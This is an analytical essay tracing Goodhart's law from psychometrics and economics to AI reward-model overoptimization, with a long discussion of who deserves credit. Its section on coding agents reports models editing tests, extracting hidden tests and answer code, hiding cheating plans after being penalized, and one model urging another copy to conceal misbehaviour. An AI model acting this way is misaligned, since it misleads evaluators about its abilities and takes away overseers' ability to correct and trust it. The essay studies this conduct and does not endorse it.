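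In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judges by replacing them with a reward model, which they called the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. A language model then optimized for one of the proxies, and the gold model scored its answers.

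They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they had the language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to write higher-scoring answers.

To express how far either method had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of answers has moved away from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold scores followed these curves:

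Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The original model's average score is zero by definition. The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's faults eat into them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling would go like this:

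| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. When they then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, the formula extrapolated well. They called this "a true advance prediction", and it also passes Worrall's test because they did not need the new results to build the formula.

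Good extrapolation is weaker evidence for the reinforcement learning formula, because the formula was chosen partly for extrapolating well. The researchers had also tried a version with ln(1 + d) in place of ln d, which behaves better near zero, but dropped it because it extrapolated much worse.

Both coefficients of the best-of-n curve changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores.

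### What the four categories added to the curves

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying out functions on their data, not by deriving them from a theory of Goodhart's law. Someone who had never heard of the taxonomy could have made the same forecast for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues also point out that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already published very similar rise-and-fall curves from toy environments in 2020, with a theory in which the proxy leaves out some of the features that people care about.

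After presenting the curves, Gao and colleagues discuss how much of the result each of the taxonomy's four categories could explain. They start with a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold scores are normal and the noise is either normal or confined to a narrow range, the shrinkage formula applies, at least approximately, and the expected gold score rises with the proxy score, no matter how high the proxy score gets. The measured gold score fell, so either the noise had some other shape or something besides noise contributed to the result.

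This is a real inference, of the diagnostic kind a taxonomy ought to support. The mathematics is Kelley's, but his formula doesn't prompt anyone to ask which of several mechanisms produced a bad result.

Gao and colleagues then attribute the fall mostly to the extremal type, which they measure with β, and treat the gap between α and the slope of the proxy's scores as regressional. They don't rule out heavy-tailed noise, which can also make the score on the true goal rise and then fall back. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso later found that the errors of some other reward models were consistent with light tails, which supports the extremal explanation but doesn't prove it.

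The theorems suggest that independent noise of any shape can't push the average goal below that of a random draw. A sharper check is therefore to look for a gold score below the original model's zero, which would rule out independent noise as the explanation. With the invented coefficients above, the best-of-n curve reaches zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers per question. Reinforcement learning is a more practical way to look for such a score because it can produce a much larger KL divergence from the original model.

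The causal category did less well. Gao and colleagues expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their experiments, so they could not tell the two apart. They also use answer length to illustrate both the extremal and the causal type. Longer answers are better only up to a point in the extremal example, while in the causal one, informative answers tend to be both long and good, and the proxy learns to reward length.

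Their causal example conflicts with Garrabrant's definition, under which causal failure can't occur when one only selects among existing options. Suppose informative answers average 300 words and empty ones 100. Picking the longest of ten existing answers tends to find an informative one, so selecting for length works. But training the model to write longer answers may only produce padding. So by his definition, best-of-n sampling can't produce causal failure, but reinforcement learning might.

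Gao and colleagues also changed the meaning of "adversarial". Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's, while Gao and colleagues' requires the policy, meaning the language model in training, to actively manipulate the proxy. The newer definition is easier to apply to a program because nobody has to establish the program's goals. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such manipulation, but the category helped them make a conditional forecast that their curves might break down once models were capable of it.

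### Smooth curves and one bad riddle

Demski and Garrabrant expected extremal failure to be a sharp change. If Gao and colleagues were right that β measures the extremal type, the change was gradual, and the loss in the formula grows from the start.

The curve was smooth only in the average over many questions, though, and an average can hide sudden failures on a single question. For "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer at n = 10 was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was an answer about a tornado and sharp debris, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues also reported abrupt changes in some reinforcement learning environments.

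The riddle also shows a limit of the design, since the gold model scored the pothole answer slightly higher than the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture the gap between the gold labels and what people really want.

Gao and colleagues' results support the advice to stop short of the extreme, because the gold score peaks before the optimization ends. Best-of-n sampling is close to quantilization, since taking the best of 1,000 answers is much like picking at random from the top 0.2%. A KL divergence penalty, a form of regularization, helped no more than stopping early. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, although they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

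Manheim and Garrabrant claim that stronger optimization makes Goodhart effects more important. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy much sooner than a smaller one. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues infer that the larger model does not apply more optimization to the reward model, though they tested only these two sizes.

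KL divergence is no better than capability for comparing optimization power across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get comparable effects. Without a common scale, we can tell whether one type of failure appears at a lower level of optimization than another only within a single method.

Gao and colleagues also calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the gold score. They observe that new rounds would reduce the extremal losses but not the regressional ones. This follows from their assumption that α stays the same in every round, not from the taxonomy, although it sounds like a prediction from it.

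### An index from the theory of incentives

Economists' models offer a competing account. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI systems. It doesn't cite the taxonomy and reports no experiment.

In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, of which its developer measures only some. The system gives each quality a weight that mixes two things: the reward for that quality, r, and its true value to the developer, w. A number λ between 0 and 1 says how much the reward counts. Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each quality as the system's weight divided by the true value:

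Measured quality: D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

Unmeasured quality: D = 1 − λ

Wang and Huang's main proposition is that the system puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, or at least never too much. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. They add that a developer can often work out r from the reward model by calculating how the score responds to each quality, which an employer can't do with a supervisor's opinion. They therefore say that developers can compute the index before releasing a system and see which qualities the system will overdo and which it will neglect.

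Their rule for reading the index is wrong as stated. Their first corollary, which assumes that effort is equally productive everywhere, says that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, λ is 0.5, and the developer measures only the first and rewards it at half its true value. The indices are then 0.75 and 0.5, so the corollary implies that both qualities get too little effort, which is impossible for a system that spends its whole budget. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the developer would want effort split equally, but the system puts 31% into the second quality and 69% into the first, which is too much even though the first quality's index is below 1.

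Whether a quality gains or loses effort depends on how its index compares with the others. The same mistake affects the opposite case, since a quality with an index of 1.1 will lose effort to one with an index of 2. The main proposition still holds, because it depends only on the unmeasured qualities having the lowest index.

Wang and Huang also argue that giving a system more tools makes reward hacking worse without limit. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and a developer can't check every combination, so the share of qualities that anyone measures shrinks towards zero. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion about harm doesn't follow from their model. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable qualities, with rewards equal to true values, λ = 0.5 and the same square-root rule. If the developer measures 50 of the qualities, the system delivers about 5% less value than it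 could. If she measures only one, the loss is about 0.5%, because the system follows her own values for nearly everything. The loss grows only if the reward for the few measured qualities rises as the others go unmeasured, which may well happen in practice but isn't one of their assumptions.

Wang and Huang suggest testing the model by giving the same system different numbers of tools and checking the qualities that its evaluation ignores. Their explanations of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needlessly long answers fit the model, but researchers had already documented both behaviors.

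The index gives every unmeasured quality the same value, 1 − λ, so a developer can't use it to tell which of them will cause trouble. The proven part of the theory also assumes that the developer sees the measured qualities accurately, so it doesn't cover a system that fakes a test result. Wang and Huang only conjecture that systems begin to weaken their own evaluation above some threshold of capability, which they connect with the treacherous turn.

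### How much a safe objective has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, cite both the taxonomy and Holmstrom and Milgrom, but use neither. They ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a highly capable system can safely maximize it. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

(1/p) × K

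where p is the chance that the system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might face. K depends on how much better than an arbitrary outcome the result has to be. They conclude that the requirement is impractically large, and that disaster comes from competence, since a system that acts at random is mostly harmless.

The conclusion depends heavily on the values assumed. If an arbitrary outcome scores 0.01, safety requires 0.5, and p is one in a million, K is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, the text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues reach millions or billions of terabytes by supposing that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes. Their basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by letting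 a system generalize within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would remain very large.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however tight the limit on information, optimizing some proxy to a limited degree will beat the best that an uninformed system could do. Value therefore rises and then collapses, as in the experiments with the gold model. They cite those experiments, which came four years earlier, so the theorem did not predict them. The theorem supports Garrabrant's advice to hold back, but neither specifies where to stop.

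### Agents that look for the answers

By 2025 AI systems were writing and running programs on their own, which gave them new ways to earn a score. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so a coding agent can pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, for instance by editing the tests. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating almost vanished.

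METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had noticed a similar pattern in 2025 with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could usually see the whole scoring program, and in fewer than 1% of runs on another set of tasks, where it usually couldn't.

Secrecy therefore seemed to work for a time, but it worked less well on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. METR (2026) found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer in another. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

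This made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how one treats the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
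| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest estimate puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and the highest is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considers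 none of the estimates robust and, based on other evidence, thinks the model is not far ahead of its rivals.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says OpenAI used that right to check for confidential material and that the review changed no conclusions, but METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Garrabrant was right to doubt secrecy, but superintelligence was too high a threshold, since METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol could even automate AI research. The taxonomy was not needed to foresee the problem, since Amodei and colleagues had already listed tampering and schools lock up their exam papers.

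It is also unclear which category this cheating belongs to. It could be causal, because reading a hidden test raises the score without improving the work, or extremal, because only a strong search is likely to find the strategy. By Gao and colleagues' definition it is adversarial. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant considered the same question for systems that take control of their own reward, and suggested that such behaviour might be extremal, causal, "or a fifth, or something all its own". The taxonomy therefore had no settled place, and so no settled remedy, for one of the main failures people feared from AI.

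Concealment is a harder problem. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a reasoning model's chain of thought often contained plans to cheat during training. When they penalized such thoughts, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

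That reasoning goes back to Bostrom's treacherous turn. It is sensible as a precaution, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, since less visible cheating would fit both a model that has stopped cheating and one that hides it better. METR says evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to distinguish the two.

### Prediction or accommodation

| Finding | Who implied it beforehand | The taxonomy's part |
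|---|---|---|
| The gold score rises and then falls | Engineers who used surrogate models; Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) | Also implied it, but later than the engineers |
| Its value at n = 60,000 | Gao and colleagues' fitted curve | None |
| Normal noise alone can't explain the fall | Kelley's formula | Prompted the question |
| On average, the decline is gradual | No earlier theory discussed here | Expected a sharp change |
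| Hiding the tests helps, until a model finds them | Amodei and colleagues, in outline | Expected secrecy to last longer |
| A model hides its plans when they are penalized | Bostrom, in outline | Borrowed the idea |

The taxonomy has no clear predictive success of its own by Lakatos's standard. An older theory or common sense had already supplied the forecasts that came true. The taxonomy went further than its rivals in predicting that extremal failure would be sudden, but the best measurements so far mostly suggest otherwise. Apart from the inference about noise and the warning that manipulation could break the curves, AI researchers have used the taxonomy only to explain results after the fact.

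The taxonomy's rivals have not done much better. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implied, decades before anyone built a reward model, that a system will neglect what nobody measures. But Wang and Huang's more precise version has not yet been tested experimentally, and Marklund and colleagues have proved theorems without testing them. The only clearly successful advance prediction came from a curve that Gao and colleagues chose because it fit their data.

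It is still unclear whether the types appear in the predicted order. Manipulation became prominent late, as Demski and Garrabrant expected. But the program on Krakovna's list that deleted its target file appeared years earlier and used far weaker optimization. It refutes the predicted order only if such a simple program can count as an adversary.

A fairer test would use the distinction between selection and intervention, where the taxonomy makes a prediction that a theory of noise does not. The test would use the same proxy in two arms, only to choose among existing answers in one and to train the model in the other, and compare gold scores at equal proxy scores. If causal Goodhart matters, the training arm should have lower gold scores. Gao and colleagues ran both arms, though they weren't testing for this. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n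 sampling to reach the same gold score, as the causal category would suggest, but its gold score went on to reach a higher peak.

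## How credit should be divided

In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law of eponymy and credited it to the sociologist Robert Merton, so that the law would apply to itself. Goodhart's law looks like another example. In 2018 Jeffery Rodamar argued in the statistics magazine *Significance* that Campbell had the idea before Goodhart.

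Arguments over credit are hard to settle because people claim it on four different grounds. Someone may have stated an idea first, found it without knowing of earlier versions, passed it on to the people who used it, or worked out what it means for machines. Few people can claim all four. Lindquist, for example, warned about overused tests 24 years before Goodhart stated his law, but AI researchers didn't get the idea from him.

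### Campbell or Goodhart?

If only finished formulations count, Goodhart came first by about a year, because he stated his law in 1975 and Campbell's best-known statement dates from 1976. Rodamar also counts earlier versions of Campbell's idea, which go back to 1969. In a November 2018 draft, Manheim wrote that the two men had noted the problem independently, and did not say who came first. In the January 2020 version, he put Campbell first and cited Rodamar.

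Rodamar is probably right that Campbell preceded Goodhart, but his standard doesn't make Campbell the discoverer. If early versions count, Lindquist (1951) and Ridgway (1956) both preceded him. In 1971, after Campbell's essay but before Goodhart, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz also described how people game tasks whose goals are complex or subtle.

It is also doubtful that Campbell and Goodhart discovered the same thing. In *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, the blogger alexwlchan writes that Goodhart's law is about the value of a measure, while Campbell's is about the social pressure and corruption that a measure causes. People in the technology industry usually cite Goodhart, but the post quotes Cat Hicks's view that they mostly mean Campbell.

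Merton thought independent discovery was the normal case in science. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries closely and found that 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Thomas Kuhn had already questioned such counts in 1959, when he found that the scientists who supposedly discovered the conservation of energy at about the same time had not really said the same thing. Campbell and Goodhart fit Kuhn's description better than Merton's.

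The optimizer's curse is a clearer example of a multiple discovery. If Smith and Winkler had never written their paper, Gelman and his co-authors would still have published the result a year later. But so few people cited their version that it might have reached hardly anyone.

The wording of Goodhart's law shows how much someone can contribute just by passing an idea on. Goodhart wrote about statistical regularities and control in monetary policy. In 1996 the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, in a chapter on the history of accountability, generalized this to the claim that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. A year later Strathern cited Hoskin and gave the claim its familiar wording.

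Gao and colleagues credit Hoskin with the law's modern formulation, and Campbell and Goodhart with many of its key ideas. Marklund and colleagues state the law in Strathern's words and cite her, but their bibliography contains nothing by Goodhart or Campbell. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", meaning that an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source.

### Wiener's bottle factory

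"Anticipating proxy failure in AI" could mean foreseeing any of five things: that measures fail under pressure, that a machine will pursue its objective literally, which mechanisms cause the failure, how the failure grows with optimization, and what limits it. Evaluators knew that measures fail under pressure decades before anyone trained a language model, but a school inspector could know this without having any view about machines.

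The idea of a wish granted too literally is ancient. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare AI systems that satisfy the letter of an objective with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, applied the idea to machines that learn in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He was writing soon after Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat Samuel. Wiener thought that such machines could develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen, and do so too fast for the programmers to follow.

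One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsellable bottles, before he realizes he should have stopped production months earlier. Suppose a bottle costs 2 to make and sells for 3, and 1,000 people a day want one. At 1,000 bottles a day the factory earns 1,000, at 1,500 it breaks even, and at 2,000 it loses 1,000. Output is a good proxy for profit until it exceeds demand, so this is an example of extremal Goodhart, which Garrabrant named 57 years later.

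Wiener's other main example is a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything the country cares about, including national survival.

Wiener concluded that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition about interference matters because the factory owner could have saved himself by looking in the warehouse, whereas Wiener feared machines that act too quickly for anyone to look.

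Samuel published a rebuttal the same year. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. This misses the danger Wiener described, because the bottle factory does exactly what its programmer told it to do.

Wiener therefore has a very strong claim to the second of the five things and some claim to the last, but little claim to the others. He doesn't explain how a measure that tracked the goal for years could stop doing so, and he has no model of noise, of causes or of people who exploit a measure. He also doesn't describe how the damage depends on the strength of the optimization, although his bottle factory example suggests it.

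### Many sources for the limits

Ideas for limiting proxy failure have the most scattered origins. Trust regions come from numerical analysis, weaker bonuses from Holmstrom and Milgrom, and quantilization, which picks at random from the better options, from Jessica Taylor. Demski and Garrabrant credit Taylor but point out that a quantilizing system has no particular reason to keep this restriction when it improves itself or builds another system.

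They also credit Daniel Dewey with a 2011 proposal against systems that tamper with their own reward. Suppose a cleaning robot can either clean a room, which will make its meter read 10, or rig the meter to read 100. A robot that maximizes future readings will rig the meter. Dewey's alternative is to predict the outcome of each plan and score it with the current measure. A dirty room with a rigged meter then scores 0, so the robot cleans. This removes the incentive to tamper, but the designer still has to find a good measure. If the robot's goal is to satisfy people, it could still try to make them want something easier to supply.

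Demski and Garrabrant also take up an idea from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), who suggested that reports about a situation should come from outside it. If the robot learns about a room only from the meter in that room, a broken meter can make the room look perfect forever. Reports from other rooms can expose the error.

Credit for limits on optimization also tends to go to whichever paper is convenient to cite. Marklund and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues for early stopping, which means ending a system's training before it has fully optimized its objective, but engineers had used it to reduce overfitting since about 1990. Marklund and colleagues also name their theorem about the benefits of limited optimization "Goldilocks' Law", although the field already has many terms.

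### What later researchers cited

Four papers from different years show which parts of the older work reached AI researchers.

| Paper | Credited for the law | Use of the taxonomy | Other debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski and Garrabrant, 2019 | Goodhart (1975) | Organizes their discussion of the law | Smith and Winkler for the optimizer's curse; Taylor for quantilization |
| Thomas and Uminsky, 2020 | A 2015 encyclopedia entry by Goodhart; Strathern | Summarized as related work | Bevan and Hood for kinds of gaming |
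| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Hoskin; Campbell and Goodhart for key ideas | Organizes part of their discussion of results | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for similar curves |
| Marklund and colleagues, 2026 | Strathern | Cited in a list, not used | Holmstrom and Milgrom, among others, for incentives |

Demski and Garrabrant's paper is weak evidence of influence because Garrabrant was citing himself. But it put his categories in front of people interested in a broader problem they call robust delegation, in which someone hands a task to a successor more capable than she is and needs it to keep pursuing her goals. They describe this as a special kind of principal–agent problem, so they had noticed the connection to economics. They also say that regressional Goodhart is better known as the optimizer's curse, which fairly acknowledges that the category was old.

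Gao and colleagues are better evidence because they had no stake in the taxonomy. They called it useful and worked through all four categories. They also described work by Xingyou Song and colleagues on "observational overfitting" as closely related to causal Goodhart. In observational overfitting, a program may learn to act on irrelevant details of what it sees, such as the timer in a video game, because they happened to track progress during training. Without the category, readers might not have connected this with failing metrics.

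However, later researchers lost track of some of the older statistics. Gao and colleagues proved Kelley's shrinkage formula in an appendix without citing Kelley. They got their question about noise from the taxonomy, which did not mention that psychometricians had answered it in the 1920s.

In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar made the most thorough attempt to build on the categories. They began with an existing scheme that separates what the designer wants, the objective she writes down, and the objective the system's behaviour reveals. They added two intermediate steps, the best objective expressible in the chosen form and the code that implements the written objective, and asked which Goodhart effect belongs in each gap between steps.

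On their account, a gap between what the designer wants and the best objective she can express is regressional. A gap between that objective and the one she wrote is extremal. For example, a program in a boat-racing game went in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A gap between the written objective and its implementation is causal, as when a program rewarded for delivering diamonds alters its reward function so that rocks count too.

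Adversarial Goodhart would not fit into any one gap, because an adversary can exploit a difference anywhere. Krakovna and Kumar also doubted their boundary between regressional and extremal effects, since a poor choice of form can cause systematic errors as well as small ones. The taxonomy already had both problems.

Krakovna later wrote that the exercise had clarified her understanding, but that few people had engaged with it. She took this as a sign that connecting different classifications of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought. Her experience is a reason not to judge the taxonomy's influence by citation counts alone. Many papers cite the taxonomy, but only a few researchers, such as Thomas and Kwa in their work on heavy-tailed noise, asked a different question because of it.

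### Contracts, loan applicants and peacocks

Other researchers identified the same problem in AI while drawing little on the taxonomy. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, posted "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" in April 2018, a month after Manheim and Garrabrant's paper. They compared a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't set out what the parties should do in every circumstance. Economists have long regarded nearly all contracts as incomplete, because writing down every case costs too much.

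Suppose a woman hires a mover for a day. There are 1,000 fragile things he might break, each with a one in 1,000 chance of standing in his way. Replacing any one of them would cost her 200, and writing a clause about it would cost 1. Each clause would save her 0.2 on average, so she rationally writes none, even though her expected loss without them is 200.

The mover walks around her vase anyway, because he knows that custom and law supply terms the contract omits, such as taking reasonable care. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that designers can't fix the problem just by writing better rewards, and that AI systems will need some way to learn and apply the norms that fill the gaps in human contracts.

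None of the four categories leads to this conclusion. Someone using the taxonomy asks how a given proxy will fail, while someone thinking about contracts asks why incomplete instructions work as well as they do among people. The second question is arguably more useful to a designer, although the answer is harder to implement.

In 2023, Hennessy and Goodhart instead started from the Lucas critique and structural econometrics. In the example with a coefficient of 2, each applicant's gaming raised her prediction by 1. If the statistician halves the coefficient, the applicant inflates her characteristic half as much and each unit counts half as much, so the prediction rises by only 0.25. The distortion is proportional to the square of the coefficient.

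Ridge regression, a standard technique in machine learning, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. Engineers use it because smaller coefficients are less sensitive to noise in the training data. With costs of this kind, it also limits the gain from gaming. Koretz found that making tests more consistent reduced noise but helped teachers coach, so a remedy for noise can either limit gaming or help it. Hennessy and Goodhart could calculate the effect because they modelled how applicants respond.

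The broadest alternative is a 2023 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* by Yohan John and three colleagues, who called the phenomenon "proxy failure" and looked for it in brains, economies and ecosystems. In one of their examples, officials in colonial Hanoi paid for rats' tails, so people cut off the tails and let the rats go on breeding. In another, peahens choose males by their tails because healthy males tend to have better ones. If so, males with bigger tails leave more offspring, and tails can evolve to be larger even where they no longer indicate better health.

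John and colleagues proposed a single mechanism for all these cases, joining many named effects into one. Whenever a regulator rewards or selects agents by an imperfect proxy, the agents come under pressure that tends to make the proxy worse. The regulator may be a government, a brain or a peahen, and no agent has to intend anything. Their account is a better guide to where proxy failure will occur, but Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms is more helpful to someone who has to fix a particular metric, because the remedy depends on the mechanism.

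The journal printed the article with commentaries from other researchers. Wendy Higgins and colleagues discussed poor measurement in psychology, where a scale may be a bad proxy before anyone has optimized it. Heather Browning applied the idea to measures of animal welfare. Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers extended it to people who deliberately misunderstand an instruction. Their examples included genies, and Wiener had used magic that follows instructions literally to explain machines 64 years earlier.

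### Three groups with a claim

Economists and evaluators can claim credit for discovering Goodhart's law, measuring its effects and working out what to do about it. Researchers had found test scores rising without matching gains in learning years before anyone trained a reward model. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when an employer should pay no bonus, and the taxonomy contains no comparable guidance. By 2016, Hardt and his colleagues had applied the law, by name, to machine learning.

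One objection is that their agents were people or firms whose preferences the analyst already knew and whom the principal could pay. This excludes agents that might emerge from a search for a good program and have goals nobody chose. The objection is right about such agents but much weaker for ordinary reward hacking. Thomas and Uminsky identified that problem using only Goodhart's law and the definition of deep learning. Training a model means optimizing a measure, so the measure is a target from the beginning.

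Statisticians have the advantage of precision. Anyone who knew Kelley's formula could predict that the top-scoring answers from a noisy reward model would be worse than their scores indicated, and by how much if the noise was normally distributed. Haavelmo, whose work belongs as much to statistics as to economics, had distinguished prediction from intervention by 1943. The later theorems on heavy tails also belong to statistics, even if their authors describe them differently.

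The best reply is Demski and Garrabrant's argument that a Bayesian correction is trustworthy only if the truth is among the possibilities it allows for, and that computing it is often impractical. Suppose an analyst assumes that a charity's true value and the error in its estimate are both normally distributed, with a mean of zero and equal variance. She would then mark an estimate of 100 down to 50. If the 100 is really a typing error, the true value is probably close to zero, and her correction has removed only about half of the error. But this is an argument for better statistical models, which the taxonomy doesn't supply.

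The third group works on agent foundations, the branch of AI safety theory that studies what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. These researchers asked what would happen under very strong optimization before any machine was capable of it. Yudkowsky explained in 2016 why a system could look safe while it was weak, and Christiano described adversaries that arise inside a prediction method. Taylor proposed a limit on optimization with a provable bound. Garrabrant collected the mechanisms and gave them names that people remembered.

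Much of this was borrowed or untested. Wiener and Bostrom had already described machines that take their purposes too literally, and the mechanisms came from older fields. Gao and colleagues found how failure grows with optimization by fitting curves to data, not by deriving them from Garrabrant's categories. Still, it was valuable to ask early what happens when an optimizer exploits every flaw in its instructions. An economist in 2010 had the tools to study this but little reason to, because no employee exploits flaws so thoroughly.

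### Who contributed what

The table gives the grounds for credit for each of the five parts of the problem. It lists the people discussed here and probably omits others with a good claim, since researchers keep finding earlier versions.

| What someone had to see | Early statements | Independent or parallel work | Passed it on | Applied it to machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures fail under pressure | Lindquist; Ridgway; Campbell | Goodhart | Hoskin; Strathern | Hardt and colleagues; Amodei and colleagues |
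| A machine pursues its objective literally | Midas and similar fables | Unclear, since everyone knew the fables | Bostrom; Yudkowsky; Russell | Wiener |
| The mechanisms | Kelley for noise; Shimodaira for extrapolation; Haavelmo for causes; Kerr, then Holmstrom and Milgrom, for incentives | Smith and Winkler; Gelman and colleagues | Muehlhauser; Manheim and Garrabrant | Amodei and colleagues; Christiano; Garrabrant |
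| How failure grows with optimization | Engineers who used surrogate models | Thomas and Kwa; El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Gao and colleagues | Yudkowsky; Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell |
| What limits it | Levenberg; Holmstrom and Milgrom | Smith, on uncertain indicators | Demski and Garrabrant | Wiener; Dewey; Taylor |

The column for spreading ideas is the least certain, because a bibliography lists the sources an author chose to acknowledge, which may not be where she first met the ideas. An engineer may have learned about regression to the mean at school, Goodhart's law from a joke, and the four categories from a colleague, then cited whichever paper came up first in a search.
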